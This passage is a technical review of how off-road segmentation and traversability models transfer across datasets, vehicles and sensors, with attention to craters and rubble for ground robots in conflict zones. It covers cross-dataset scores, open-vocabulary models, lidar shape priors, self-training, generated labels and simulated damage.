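Hagmanns and colleagues trained the off-road network GANav separately on RUGD, RELLIS-3D and GOOSE. They then trained the GOOSE model further (fine-tuned it) on GOOSE-Ex. They compared the results using six groups of labels: smooth, rough, bumpy, forbidden, obstacle and background. The table shows the mIoU of each model on each dataset's test images.

| Training images | RUGD | RELLIS-3D | GOOSE | GOOSE-Ex |
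|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUGD | 89.1% | 24.8% | 17.7% | 23.0% |
| RELLIS-3D | 15.4% | 74.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| GOOSE | 21.6% | 36.9% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| GOOSE, then GOOSE-Ex | 29.4% | 45.6% | 41.4% | 54.9% |

These scores are very low. If one group covered 60% of the pixels, a model that gave every pixel that label would score 60% for that group and zero for the other five, so its mIoU would be 10%. The RELLIS-3D model scored 15.4% on RUGD, even though both datasets were recorded by small wheeled robots with low sensors and neither site had been shelled.

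High scores on test images from a model's own training dataset did not predict good transfer to other datasets. The RUGD model had the highest such score in the table, 89.1%, but scored 64 points lower on its next-best dataset. Hagmanns and colleagues take the high same-dataset scores as a sign that the training and test images in RUGD and RELLIS-3D vary little. This is consistent with the spacing of RUGD's labelled frames, since the robot moved only about 33 cm between them.

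The GOOSE model's score dropped only one point from GOOSE to RELLIS-3D, but this is less impressive than it looks because a model that scores only 38% on its own dataset doesn't have much to lose on another. Hagmanns and colleagues had not tuned GANav for GOOSE. Kim, Lee and An (2025) report 88.8% on GOOSE's validation images with a larger network trained only on GOOSE, although they may have grouped the classes differently.

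Fine-tuning on GOOSE-Ex gave the most encouraging result in the table. It raised the score on RUGD by 7.8 points and on RELLIS-3D by 8.7, although the model had trained on neither dataset. This agrees with the WarNav result that a mixture of datasets beats any single one. It also has the same weakness, because the fine-tuned model saw about 4,000 more images as well as more varied ones, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

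Some of the loss must also come from the labels. If tall grass is labelled "rough" in one dataset and "forbidden" in another, a model can recognise the grass perfectly and still be marked wrong. In *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of Visual Semantic Segmentation Models for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Pascual-Hernández, Paniego and colleagues trained models on RELLIS-3D, on GOOSE or on both, using either each dataset's original classes or a coarser list that fits both. Comparing the two lists on the same images shows how much the choice of classes matters.

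Pascual-Hernández and colleagues also altered the training images, lightly for tests within a dataset and strongly for tests across datasets. Strong alterations should help a model cope with unfamiliar scenes, so a model trained without them would probably do worse on the cross-dataset tests. All their models started from weights trained on Cityscapes, so none learned from off-road images alone. They have published the trained models, which anyone could run on WarNav's 200 labelled images without further training.

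### Changing the vehicle and its camera height

GOOSE and GOOSE-Ex share one class list and one labelling policy, so their labels need no conversion. That makes them the better pair for studying how well a model transfers to a different vehicle. Hagmanns and colleagues trained four networks on GOOSE, which was recorded from a car, and tested them on data from the robot dog and the excavator before and after fine-tuning on GOOSE-Ex. They published the scores after fine-tuning and the gains, and subtracting the gains gives the scores from before. The table uses broad categories, such as vegetation, terrain and vehicle.

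| Network | Input | Robot dog, before | Robot dog, after | Excavator, before | Excavator, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-LiteSeg | Camera | 44.1% | 64.7% | 25.6% | 47.9% |
| DDRNet | Camera | 43.0% | 65.1% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
| PTv3 | Lidar | 40.6% | 70.7% | 28.3% | 57.4% |
| MSeg3D | Lidar | 29.8% | 60.9% | 14.1% | 34.2% |

With the full list of classes, PP-LiteSeg had a mean IoU of 2.1% on the excavator before fine-tuning. Rare classes with an IoU of zero lower such averages, but 2.1% is still close to useless.

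The lidar networks transferred no better than the camera networks here, even though lidar measures shape and doesn't depend on colour or light. When a lidar is mounted at a different height, its beams hit the ground at different distances, so the same field produces a different pattern of points. Mathur, Chapoutot and Filliat (2025), in *Improving Domain Generalisable LiDAR Semantic Segmentation In Off-Road Environments with Auxiliary Tasks*, also find that current lidar segmentation methods mostly target structured environments and don't generalise to off-road ones.

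The excavator remained harder even after fine-tuning. Hagmanns and colleagues attribute this to its unusual field of view, which shows mostly ground and little sky, an easy class.

We cannot attribute the whole drop to the vehicle, because the location also changed. The robot dog carried its sensors in two arrangements, one low and one high, but each used a different camera, and the published scores combine both arrangements. A cleaner experiment would mount two identical cameras on one vehicle, at heights of 0.5 m and 1.5 m, drive it around a field and score the same model on both sets of images. The experiment would be cheap, and its result is probably the most useful number missing from this literature for anyone who wants to use a model trained on car images in a small UGV.

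Fine-tuning gained between 18 and 33 points without images from a war. A UGV manufacturer can drive its own vehicle around a quarry at home and label a few thousand frames, which would remove much of the domain gap caused by the vehicle but not the gap caused by war damage.

### OT-Drive and the transfer from ORFD to ORAD-3D

*OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that transferred surprisingly well between off-road datasets. After training on ORFD, it reached 89.79% on ORAD-3D with no further training.

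ORFD has about 12,000 frames from 30 scenes in grassland, forest and countryside, including rain, snow, fog and darkness. Its labels have two classes, road and non-road. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Min, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes ORAD-3D, a newer and larger dataset with 57,808 frames in 145 sequences recorded across China. Its labels also mark puddles, rocks, vehicles, pedestrians and the uncertain edges of the road. OT-Drive reduces the task to classifying each pixel as traversable or not.

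The dataset was recorded from a Mazda saloon with a camera and lidar kit on its roof. This limits how rough the ground can be, since a saloon could not drive far across a cratered field. Cement and asphalt roads make up 22% of the frames, and mud 2%. Each sequence covers about 100 m, so the whole dataset covers roughly 14.5 km of ground, at about four frames per metre.

OT-Drive takes a colour image and a map of surface normals, which give the direction each patch of ground faces. It combines them in four steps.

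**Describing the scene.** A network pretrained to match images with captions compares an image with short texts describing the weather, time of day and road type. It gives each option a probability, for example 80% for snow, 90% for night and 50% for gravel.

The software multiplies these probabilities to get a probability for each combination of conditions. Snow, night and gravel together get 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36%. Each combination has two stored vectors, one representing traversable ground in such a scene and the other representing everything else. The software averages each type of vector over all combinations, weighted by probability, to produce two scene anchors. The model can therefore form anchors for a snowy gravel road at night even if it has only trained on snow, gravel and night separately.

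**Assigning patches to anchors.** This step uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the cheapest way to move piles of earth into holes. Each of the image's $N$ patches carries an equal share of mass, $1/N$. The two anchors have capacities $m_k$, which come from a rough first segmentation. The cost $C_{ik}$ of sending patch $i$ to anchor $k$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so similar pairs are cheap. The software looks for the plan

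$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,k} C_{ik}\,\pi_{ik} - \varepsilon H(\pi), \qquad \sum_k \pi_{ik} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ik} = m_k$$

where $\pi_{ik}$ is the mass sent from patch $i$ to anchor $k$. The entropy term $H$, with weight $\varepsilon$, lets a patch divide its mass between the two anchors.

For example, an image might have four patches whose costs to the traversable anchor are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and whose cost to the other anchor is always 0.5. Judged one at a time, the first three patches would count as traversable. But if the first segmentation marks only half the image as traversable, only two patches can be assigned to that anchor, and the plan with the lowest total cost (ignoring entropy) picks the first two. The third is left out because its cost to the traversable anchor is higher than theirs.

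The software does this separately for the colour image and the surface normals, each time replacing each patch's features with a mixture of the anchors assigned to it. It then averages the two results, and a decoder labels each pixel as traversable or not.

The third step is vulnerable to errors in the first segmentation. If that segmentation labels a crater as road, it overstates how much of the image is traversable, and the plan must still fill that capacity.

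Zhao and colleagues compared OT-Drive with three earlier models, all trained on ORFD and tested on 26 scenes from ORAD-3D. They classed 22 scenes as "known" because their combination of weather, time of day and road type also occurs in the training data, and the other four as "unknown" because theirs doesn't.

| Model | All 26 scenes | 22 known scenes | 4 unknown scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 85.6% | 88.2% | 72.9% |
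| M2F2-Net | 85.9% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| ROD | 80.0% | 80.7% | 75.7% |
| OT-Drive | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a lead of 13.99 points over earlier models, but that figure covers only the four unknown scenes. The lead over all 26 scenes is 3.9 points. If each scene is one ORAD-3D sequence, the 13.99-point lead was measured on about 400 m of track.

The two datasets are also closely related, and there was not much of a domain gap between them. Chen Min is the lead author of both and a co-author of *OT-Drive*, and the datasets cover similar terrain and weather. OT-Drive scored 90.8% on nearly the same test when it trained on ORAD-3D, so training on ORFD instead lowered its score by one point. The older M2F2-Net lost about three points. ROD, which uses only the colour image, scored four points higher when it trained on ORFD than on ORAD-3D.

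OT-Drive still seems to be a real improvement for unusual conditions. In the example images, it coped with night, snow, and gravel and dirt roads. Earlier models that used surface normals did well at night but struggled in snow, while the model that used only colour images did the opposite. The earlier models also often mislabelled flat areas on gravel and dirt roads.

The scene anchors account for most of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on the two unknown scenes within ORFD itself. The model scored 73.1% without any of the parts and 94.1% with the anchors. Optimal transport, which the method is named after, added less than 0.1 points, and treating weather, time and road type separately added one more point.

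The anchors also show why this result is weak evidence about shelled ground. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model works from a fixed list of scenes. It describes a scene by weather, time of day and road type, but not by damage, so a gravel road shelled last night in clear weather gets the same anchors as one that wasn't shelled.

### Why 89.79% cannot be set beside 25%

The mIoU scores of OT-Drive and GANav don't establish that OT-Drive solved the problem GANav failed to solve. OT-Drive sorts pixels into two classes and GANav into six, so the same number of mistakes produces very different mIoU scores.

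Suppose two models each label 95% of pixels correctly. The first separates free ground, which covers 40% of the image, from everything else. Half of its errors label free ground as something else, and half do the reverse. Its IoU is then 37.5/42.5, or 88%, for free ground and 57.5/62.5, or 92%, for the rest. Its mIoU is 90%, close to OT-Drive's.

The other model has ten classes, five covering 19% of the image each and five covering 1% each. It misses all five small classes and assigns their pixels to the large classes in equal shares. Each large class then has an IoU of 19/20, or 95%, and each small class has an IoU of zero. The mIoU is 47.5%, although this model gets as many pixels wrong as the first.

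The effect also appears in the GOOSE-Ex tests, where a fine-tuned PP-LiteSeg scored 63.6% on broad categories and 43.8% on the full list of classes.

A two-class score is still useful, because the planner needs to know whether the vehicle can drive somewhere, and confusing gravel with dirt does no harm. But as *SAM-VTP* points out, a binary label ties the training data to what one vehicle can cross. Separate classes for gravel, mud and rubble would let each developer decide which are drivable.

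### Open-vocabulary models on trails and in forests

All the models discussed so far learned a fixed list of classes from labelled off-road images. Foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data for others to reuse, offer a way around both the fixed list and the need for such labels. Some can do open-vocabulary segmentation, in which the user supplies the classes as text prompts when running the model. A UGV operator could type "shell crater" or "burnt-out car" without collecting any training images.

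In *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors*, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2026) tested four such systems on RELLIS-3D and WildScenes, a dataset from Australian forest trails under a high canopy. They prompted each model with the names of the dataset's classes, transferred the resulting scores to the lidar points and built a labelled 3D map. None of the models had been trained on either dataset's labels.

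| Model | RELLIS-3D (mIoU) | RELLIS-3D, with lidar shape | WildScenes (mIoU) | WildScenes, with lidar shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTAS | 20.1% | – | 14.5% | – |
| DINOv2.txt | 21.0% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 23.4% |
| OpenSeg | 21.5% | 23.1% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| SAM 3 | 28.1% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 49.6% |

Meta's SAM 3 was clearly the best, but it still fell well short of models trained on RELLIS-3D. *RMAE-ProGRess* (2026) plots about twenty of those models on a scale that runs from 40% to 58%. The comparison is rough because they labelled single images, while SAM 3 and the models it was tested against labelled a map, but the gap is wide enough for the conclusion to hold.

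*OTAS* (2025) describes the only one of the four systems designed for outdoor scenes like these. CLIP, a model that links images to text, produces noisy features for small patches of off-road images. OTAS therefore groups patches using the more stable features of another model, DINOv2. It averages the CLIP features over each group, then compares the averages with the prompts. In 3D, it also uses the position of each point, so that groups stay together in space.

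OTAS still came last by mIoU on both datasets. Alamikkotervo and Ojala report that it often confused similar classes, such as dirt with gravel and foliage with tree trunks. In WildScenes, its IoU for tree foliage was 0.4%, against 78.5% for SAM 3. The comparison was slightly uneven because, under the recommended settings, OTAS received images 224 pixels across and SAM 3 received images of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels. Twigs and leaves may have been too small for OTAS to distinguish.

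The landscape likely explains SAM 3's weaker result on RELLIS-3D. The Texas fields in that dataset are mostly grass and bushes, while the Australian forest has large trees, which SAM 3 handled well. Alamikkotervo and Ojala note that most foundation models learn from structured scenes, and that there are no clear visual boundaries between grass, bushes and soil. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* adds that background texture easily overwhelms rare or thin features, such as an isolated obstacle or a narrow gap.

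### Adding shape from lidar

The same paper improves all three of the general-purpose models with two measurements from the lidar map. Elevation is a point's height above the lowest point within 0.5 m horizontally. Sphericity describes how the points within 0.5 m are spread out. The software calculates the variance of their positions along three perpendicular directions, from the largest, $\lambda_1$, to the smallest, $\lambda_3$, and takes

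$$s = \frac{\lambda_3}{\lambda_1}$$

Flat ground spreads in two directions and hardly at all in the third, so $s$ is close to 0. The leaves of a bush spread in every direction, so $s$ is closer to 1.

To learn what each class looks like in these terms, the software takes the 5% of points that the vision model labelled most confidently as, say, bush. It counts how many fall into each combination of elevation and sphericity, and converts the counts into a share. This gives a prior for every class, which then corrects the less confident labels:

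$$\text{fused score} = \text{vision score} \times \text{prior}^{\,0.25}$$

For example, SAM 3 might give a point 0.5 for tree and 0.4 for bush, while 1% of confident tree points and 8% of confident bush points have that point's elevation and sphericity. Multiplying each score by the fourth root of the corresponding fraction gives fused scores of 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 for tree and 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.21 for bush, so the label changes from tree to bush.

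SAM 3 gained 6.3 points on RELLIS-3D and 1.7 on WildScenes. The share of correctly labeled points on RELLIS-3D rose from 73.9% to 82.8%. The method needs no labels or neural network training.

However, the software needs data from the place where it will be used. It fits its priors to the map of a whole drive, then relabels that drive. A vehicle entering a village for the first time has no such map, so it would have to fit the priors as it drove or use priors fitted elsewhere, and the paper tests neither approach.

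Another limitation is that Alamikkotervo and Ojala chose the exponent of 0.25 as the best compromise across the same two datasets on which they report their results. On RELLIS-3D, every exponent they tried helped SAM 3. On WildScenes, an exponent of 1 cut its score from 47.9% to 37.8%. A unit with no labelled images from its own area couldn't tell whether a large exponent would help or hurt, so a small one would be safer.

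The method would also be of little use for finding craters. It measures elevation from the lowest nearby point, so the flat floor of a crater has an elevation of zero, the same as a road. Only points within half a metre of the edge stand out, and only once the lidar has reached the bottom of the hole, which happens very late with a low-mounted sensor. Those points would then have the elevation of a bush or a barrier, so the vehicle might avoid them as obstacles without detecting the hole.

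### The classes that fail most

SAM 3's average on RELLIS-3D hides an enormous range. The table shows the IoU for some of the 13 classes in the test.

| Class | SAM 3 | SAM 3 with lidar shape | DINOv2.txt | OTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 73.4% | 82.2% | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Tree | 68.8% | 67.5% | 19.2% | 70.8% |
| Concrete | 42.7% | 42.2% | 43.2% | 36.6% |
| Mud | 30.2% | 30.6% | 16.9% | 21.9% |
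| Puddle | 28.5% | 33.7% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| Rubble | 27.1% | 26.9% | 37.0% | 22.6% |
| Log | 12.1% | 12.6% | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| Bush | 7.2% | 49.4% | 41.0% | 9.6% |
| Fence | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Pole | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Water | 0.0% | 28.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asphalt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Bush and water account for 86% of what SAM 3 gained from lidar shape. Telling bushes from grass is useful because it lets a planner cross grass and avoid bushes, but the method barely improved results for most solid obstacles. Alamikkotervo and Ojala explain that fences, poles and barriers have similar elevation and sphericity, so the priors can't separate them. Confusing a fence with a pole is harmless, but the table doesn't show how often the models labelled either one as grass.

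In WildScenes, SAM 3 scored zero for mud, and the best of the other models reached 9%. Mud trapped Gimli, the robot carrying the wounded man near Kharkiv.

Rubble is the class closest to war damage, and SAM 3's IoU for it was 27.1%. If the area of rubble it missed equalled the area it wrongly labeled as rubble, it found about 43% of the rubble. Adding lidar shape made no difference, possibly because rubble falls between the shapes the method can tell apart. Broken stone and uneven low vegetation both have a sphericity of roughly 0.16 when their height varies by about 10 cm.

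DINOv2.txt found more of the rubble, about 54% by the same calculation, even though its overall mIoU was seven points lower than SAM 3's. A developer choosing between the two by mIoU would therefore have picked the model that missed more rubble.

Alamikkotervo and Ojala also excluded people and vehicles from the test because they move, and dirt and buildings because no such points remained within the 25 m range they used. The test therefore did not measure whether SAM 3 would detect a wounded soldier. On WildScenes, which includes dirt, SAM 3's IoU for that class was 69.8%, or 77.7% with lidar shape, which is encouraging for dirt tracks. The finished map divides space into 20 cm cubes and gives each cube the most common label inside it, which could erase a wire or a small munition even if the model had found it.

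Unlike a network with a softmax, SAM 3 scores each prompt separately, so a patch can score low for all of them. The study still gives such a patch the highest-scoring label. A UGV's software could instead treat the patch as unknown ground and slow the vehicle, provided that unfamiliar things do get low scores.

### Rubble, craters and wrecks in the off-road data

RELLIS-3D and *GO* (2025), a dataset of 1,800 labelled images that combines the class lists of RELLIS-3D and RUGD, both have a rubble class. GOOSE-Ex has debris, much of it piles of rubbish at the landfill, and plenty of loose rock from the quarry. ORAD-3D labels rocks and puddles. ORFD has no separate class for any of these. None of the papers describes a class for craters or wrecked vehicles. The rubble in RELLIS-3D, which was recorded on a Texas campus, is also unlikely to look much like a collapsed apartment block lying across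 a street.

Models trained at one peaceful site did badly at another, so there is no reason to expect them to do well at a shelled one, where the ground and many of the objects on it are unfamiliar. The size of the loss can't be carried over to war damage, because it depends on the class list, the network and the vehicle. A model trained on RUGD scored 45.6% on WarNav, which is higher than any score the RUGD-trained model in the GANav tests achieved on another peaceful dataset. But WarNav uses five different classes, and the network was also different, so the higher score does not show that terrain in Ukraine is easier than terrain in Texas.

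OT-Drive shows that a model can handle a new mixture of familiar conditions. This result applies least to conflict-affected terrain, because a hazard such as a crater is not such a mixture.

The performance of foundation models is harder to predict. SAM 3's training data presumably includes pictures of bombed streets, which GANav's does not, and SAM 3 may do better on a ruined town full of distinct objects than on a Texas field. Testing this guess would take less than a day: run SAM 3 on WarNav's labelled photographs with prompts such as "crater", "rubble" and "burnt-out car", then merge the results into WarNav's five classes and score them. The photographs come without lidar, so testing the shape priors would need another dataset. GOOSE-Ex would be a sensible place to start because it has labelled images and labelled lidar scans of the same broken ground in a landfill and a quarry.

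## Adapting with unlabelled images, simulation and the vehicle's own driving

Fine-tuning on GOOSE-Ex raised scores by 18 to 33 points, but it took thousands of labelled images from the new vehicles. Developers without labels from the area where a UGV will drive can still adapt its model in other ways.

| Method | What it needs from the site | Possible before the first drive there? |
|---|---|---|
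| Self-training | Unlabelled images | Only if someone else took them |
| Labels from a vision-language model | Unlabelled images, or images of similar ground | Yes, with similar ground |
| Learning from the vehicle's own tracks | Recorded drives | No |
| Simulated or generated images | Nothing | Yes |
| Satellite or drone images | A recent view from above | Usually |

### Self-training with a teacher and a student

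Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a model on labelled images from one setting, the source, and unlabelled images from another, the target. For example, the source could be Cityscapes and the target could be WarNav's 5,354 unlabelled photographs.

Most recent methods use self-training, which involves two copies of the same network, a teacher and a student. Khan, Chen and Liu (2024), in *C^2DA*, describe a typical cycle:

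1. The student trains on a source image with its human labels.
2. The teacher labels a target image. Researchers call the result a pseudo-label, because no person has checked it.
3. The software cuts half of the classes out of the source image, such as all its cars and people, and pastes them onto the target image along with their labels. The student trains on this mixture.
4. The software hides random patches of the target image. The student has to reproduce the teacher's labels for the whole image, including the hidden patches.
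5. The teacher's weights $\theta_T$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta_S$, and the cycle repeats with new images.

The last step uses the formula

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_T + (1-\beta)\,\theta_S$$

With $\beta$ at 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each update, so a few odd images can't change it much.

Pseudo-labels contain many errors when the two settings differ a lot. A common remedy is to train only on labels to which the teacher assigns a high probability, for example at least 90%.

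### How self-training can reinforce a mistake

That remedy works only if the teacher's confident labels are more accurate than its other labels, and for craters they may not be.

Suppose a teacher model labels 100 patches of crater, 60 wrongly as road and 40 correctly as background. It is at least 90% confident in 30 of the road labels, because those craters are shallow and the same colour as the track, but in only 10 of the background labels, because craters were rare in its training data. If the student model trains only on these 40 high-confidence patches, 75% of its labels are wrong, compared with 60% before filtering.

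The student then scores churned earth higher as road, and then the teacher does too. Craters that used to score 85% for road now pass the threshold, so the next cycle trains on even more wrong labels, with no human labels from the target domain to correct them.

Hiding patches could make this worse. In an intact city, a hidden patch surrounded by road is nearly always road, so guessing from context usually works. On a shelled road, the hidden patch may be a crater. If the teacher has labelled it as road, the student learns to label craters as road when they are surrounded by it.

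Khan and colleagues did not test their method on craters, so this prediction is based on how the method works. Someone could check it on WarNav by counting the craters that a model labels as road before and after self-training.

The list of classes causes a related problem. According to the 2020 review *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation*, standard UDA assumes that both settings contain the same classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops when one setting has classes that the other lacks. WarNav's background class nominally satisfies the assumption because Cityscapes also has background, but the background in Cityscapes doesn't include holes in the road.

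### Tests of self-training outdoors

Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues suggest UDA as the next step for WarNav and expect it to improve the scores, but they did not test it. Nobody else appears to have published a test either.

The nearest tests took place in forests. Khan and colleagues adapted a model from RUGD to 2,612 unlabelled images of another forest and ran it on a robot there. They had no labels for that forest, so they judged the results by eye. *AFRDA* (2025) reports strong performance on the same pair of datasets and accurate, stable perception on a robot outdoors. *CALI*, an earlier method by Chen, Pushp and Liu, adapted models that predict traversability directly.

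Judging a model's output by eye can reveal a gross failure, such as a whole field labelled as sky, but not whether the model misses 5% or 25% of craters. Khan and colleagues report beating earlier methods by about half a point of mIoU in their city tests, where labels exist. They also say that UDA in general has not reached the accuracy of training on real labels.

A moving robot has an advantage over a collection of photographs because it views the same ground repeatedly. *Instance-Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robotic Semantic Segmentation* (Antonazzi, Signorelli and colleagues) uses agreement between views to improve pseudo-labels. This could help with craters, which are easier to recognise up close, if the software gave the closest view the most weight. A simple majority vote would favour the distant views, since there are more of them.

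A little human labelling may help more than any of these refinements. *COARSE* (2025) combines rough labels from the new setting with detailed labels from elsewhere. Rough labels take about 7 minutes per city image and detailed ones about 90, according to a study cited in a 2026 master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. At 7 minutes each, one person could add rough labels to 100 photographs from a UGV's first mission in under 12 hours. Rough labels leave out the boundaries between classes, but a patch labelled in the middle of each crater would be enough to contradict the worst pseudo-labels.

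### Labels from a vision-language model

The Chalmers thesis itself tests a different source of labels. Magnusson and Lind (2026), in *Generalization of Monocular Semantic BEV Prediction in Low Annotated Regimes*, used CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary model, to label about 18,000 frames from the off-road dataset GO. They prompted it with names of terrain and objects, which they grouped as follows:

- **Free space:** roads, gravel, grass and similar ground
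- **High cost:** mud, puddles, water and rubble
- **Obstacle:** trees, bushes, buildings, fences and so on
- **Dynamic:** people and vehicles

A fifth group, for sky and empty background, did not count in the final scores.

Three smaller networks then learned to turn one camera image into an overhead map of the ground, 25 m across and divided into 25 cm cells. Lidar helped to position the labels during training, but the finished networks need only a camera. For comparison, Magnusson and Lind trained the same networks on hand labels, using 70% of about 1,000 labelled frames. They tested all the networks on RELLIS-3D, which none had trained on. The table shows the mIoU.

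| Network | Hand labels | Generated labels | Generated, then hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 14.1% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| FocusBEV | 15.1% | 19.9% | 24.4% |
| SimpleBEV | 23.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |

LSS and FocusBEV performed better with generated labels than with hand labels. SimpleBEV's gain was under two points, and counts as a tie because Magnusson and Lind trained each network only once and treat differences that small as possible noise.

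All of these scores are low. Guessing classes at random, in proportion to how common they are in RELLIS-3D, would score 16.6%. LSS and FocusBEV scored lower than that after training on hand labels.

Nearly all of LSS's improvement came from obstacles, where its IoU rose from 10.5% to 44.6%, compared with 41.5% for random guessing. Its IoU for free space was 37.0%, slightly below the 37.8% from labelling every cell free.

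The thesis suggests that CAT-Seg's labels transfer better because CAT-Seg learned from a much wider range of scenes than a single hand-labelled site provides. That is plausible, but the networks also trained on more than 20 times as many frames with generated labels as with hand labels. Training on the same few hundred frames with each kind of label would separate the two explanations.

### What the generated labels did to the errors

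CAT-Seg labelled common classes well but dangerous ground very poorly. Compared with hand labels, its IoU was 90.4% for free space and 87.3% for obstacles, but only 6.3% for high-cost ground. It found 43% of the high-cost pixels, but only 7% of the pixels it labelled as high-cost were correct. Magnusson and Lind point out that mud can look much like a dirt road in an ordinary colour image. The low score suggests that CAT-Seg would also label rubble poorly, since rubble is in the high-cost group, but the thesis doesn't score rubble separately. None of the prompts mentioned craters.

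The networks inherited the weakness. The next table shows how often SimpleBEV labelled cells in RELLIS-3D as free space when they were something else.

| True content of the cell | Called free, after hand labels | Called free, after generated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, puddle, water or rubble | 72.2% | 92.1% |
| Obstacle | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Person or vehicle | 73.4% | 0.1% |

Generated labels increased the total number of cells wrongly labelled as free by about 20%, but cut the share of free space that the network labelled as an obstacle from 42.8% to 30.6%. The drop in false obstacles raised SimpleBEV's mIoU slightly despite the increase in false free space, so a developer who looked only at mIoU would have chosen the model more likely to drive into mud.

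People and vehicles are the exception. After training on generated labels, SimpleBEV classified 99.5% of the cells they occupied as obstacles, which is technically wrong but makes a planner avoid them. The result may not be reliable, because the same network classified 94% of such cells as free on GO's own test images, which contained only 156 of them.

### Learning from the vehicle's own tracks

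A vehicle can also label ground by driving over it. The camera photographs a patch from a distance, and the vehicle reaches it a few seconds later. The software then marks the wheel tracks on the earlier photograph and labels those pixels according to how the crossing went. No one has to outline the ground by hand, and the labels are specific to that vehicle.

The largest recent example comes from Mars. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, used 43,000 images from 45 km of driving by NASA's Perseverance rover. They measured how well each crossing went by wheel slip,

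$$S = \frac{\lVert p_{\text{wheel}} - p_{\text{camera}} \rVert}{d_{\text{wheel}}}$$

where $p_{\text{wheel}}$ is the rover's position according to its wheels, $p_{\text{camera}}$ is its position according to its cameras, and $d_{\text{wheel}}$ is the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 m and the rover moves 0.7 m straight ahead, the slip is 0.3.

Their model predicts a range of slip for each pixel. If $q_{10}$, $q_{50}$ and $q_{90}$ are the values that it expects the slip to stay below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, the cost is

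$$\text{cost} = \max(q_{90} - q_{10},\; q_{50})$$

Two patches of ground can have the same median prediction, say 0.1, but different costs. On familiar bedrock the range might run from 0.05 to 0.2, giving a cost of 0.15. On terrain that was rare in the training data it might run from 0.05 to 0.7, giving a cost of 0.65. The planner avoids the second patch because of its wide range, which is a sensible way to treat unfamiliar ground. However, a crater that closely resembles a track could still get a narrow range and a low cost.

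On held-out Martian data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.874. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The team also ran the model on a copy of the rover on Earth, without training it on any Earth images. They added the model's costs to those from the rover's usual height map, so the geometric checks stayed in place.

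### Why a vehicle can't learn from ground that destroys it

The rover's data contained few examples of high slip. Chiu and colleagues say that collecting more varied examples would probably require unsafe driving, and nobody can rescue a stuck rover on Mars. As substitutes, they used rocks and sand ripples that the human planners or the navigation software had meant to avoid. The model therefore learned about the worst ground from these earlier judgements and could repeat any mistakes in them.

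A UGV near the front has the same problem, and its recordings can also be lost with it. If 100 vehicles try to cross a type of ground and 10 sink or get blown up, only the recordings of the 90 safe crossings survive. A model trained on them would estimate the risk as zero when it was really 10%.

Labels can also spread from safe ground to unsafe ground. Chiu and colleagues used a segmentation model to extend the label on each wheel track to the rest of the region containing it, although they gave this part of the training a small weight. On a dirt road, that region might include a crater of the same colour a metre from the wheels. *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (2025) groups similar terrain across video frames without human labels. If one of these groups included both road and crater, combining it with wheel tracks would carry the same risk.

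There are two fairly cheap ways to get examples of bad ground. A manufacturer can dig craters on its own land, drive robots into them and winch the robots out. Ukrainian operators also steer around craters on tens of thousands of missions a month, and recordings of those drives would show what experienced operators avoid. Labels from these recordings would be imperfect, because an operator may leave a good road to escape a drone or a suspected mine.

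### Simulated and generated images of damage

Simulation is an attractive way to fill gaps in real driving data. A simulator can produce craters of any size, in any light, with a perfect label for every pixel. Developers can also repeat tests that destroy the virtual vehicle as many times as they need.

Simulated images have their own domain gap, though. Moving from simulated streets to real ones is the standard test for UDA because it is hard. Khan and colleagues used two simulated datasets of city scenes, GTA-V (24,966 images) and Synthia (9,400 images), and models trained on them still need adapting to Cityscapes.

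Simulated data can work well when combined with real images. Magnusson and Lind estimated distances with DepthAnythingV2, whose developers first trained a large model on synthetic images. They then used it to label 62 million real photographs and trained smaller models on both sets. Similar training might work for craters, but depth is a much easier target because every photograph contains it, while craters are rare in most image collections.

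Ko (2022), in *Exploring deep learning based robot perception techniques for navigating outdoor terrains*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed using image-generating networks to make up for missing data on unfamiliar terrain. The data augmentation results it lists are for underwater photographs, image sharpening and sound recordings. These results may show that the techniques work, but they are not evidence about damaged ground.

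A simpler method, based on the pasting step in self-training, would be to cut craters out of photographs or simulations and paste them onto pictures of intact roads, with the correct labels. However, the model might learn to detect the edges of the pasted patch instead of the crater. A crude paste would also lack the thrown-up rims, scattered earth and, often, water of real craters.

The important test is on real damage, whatever the source of the images. ShadowNav's stereo cameras and the earthquake photographs in the WarNav experiments give some results on real holes and debris, but neither involved training on synthetic craters. A developer could add synthetic craters to the combined Cityscapes, RUGD and earthquake training set and see whether the new model finds more of WarNav's real craters. Until someone reports such a result, a high score on simulated craters mainly shows that the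 model has learned to recognise the simulator's craters.

### Satellite and drone images

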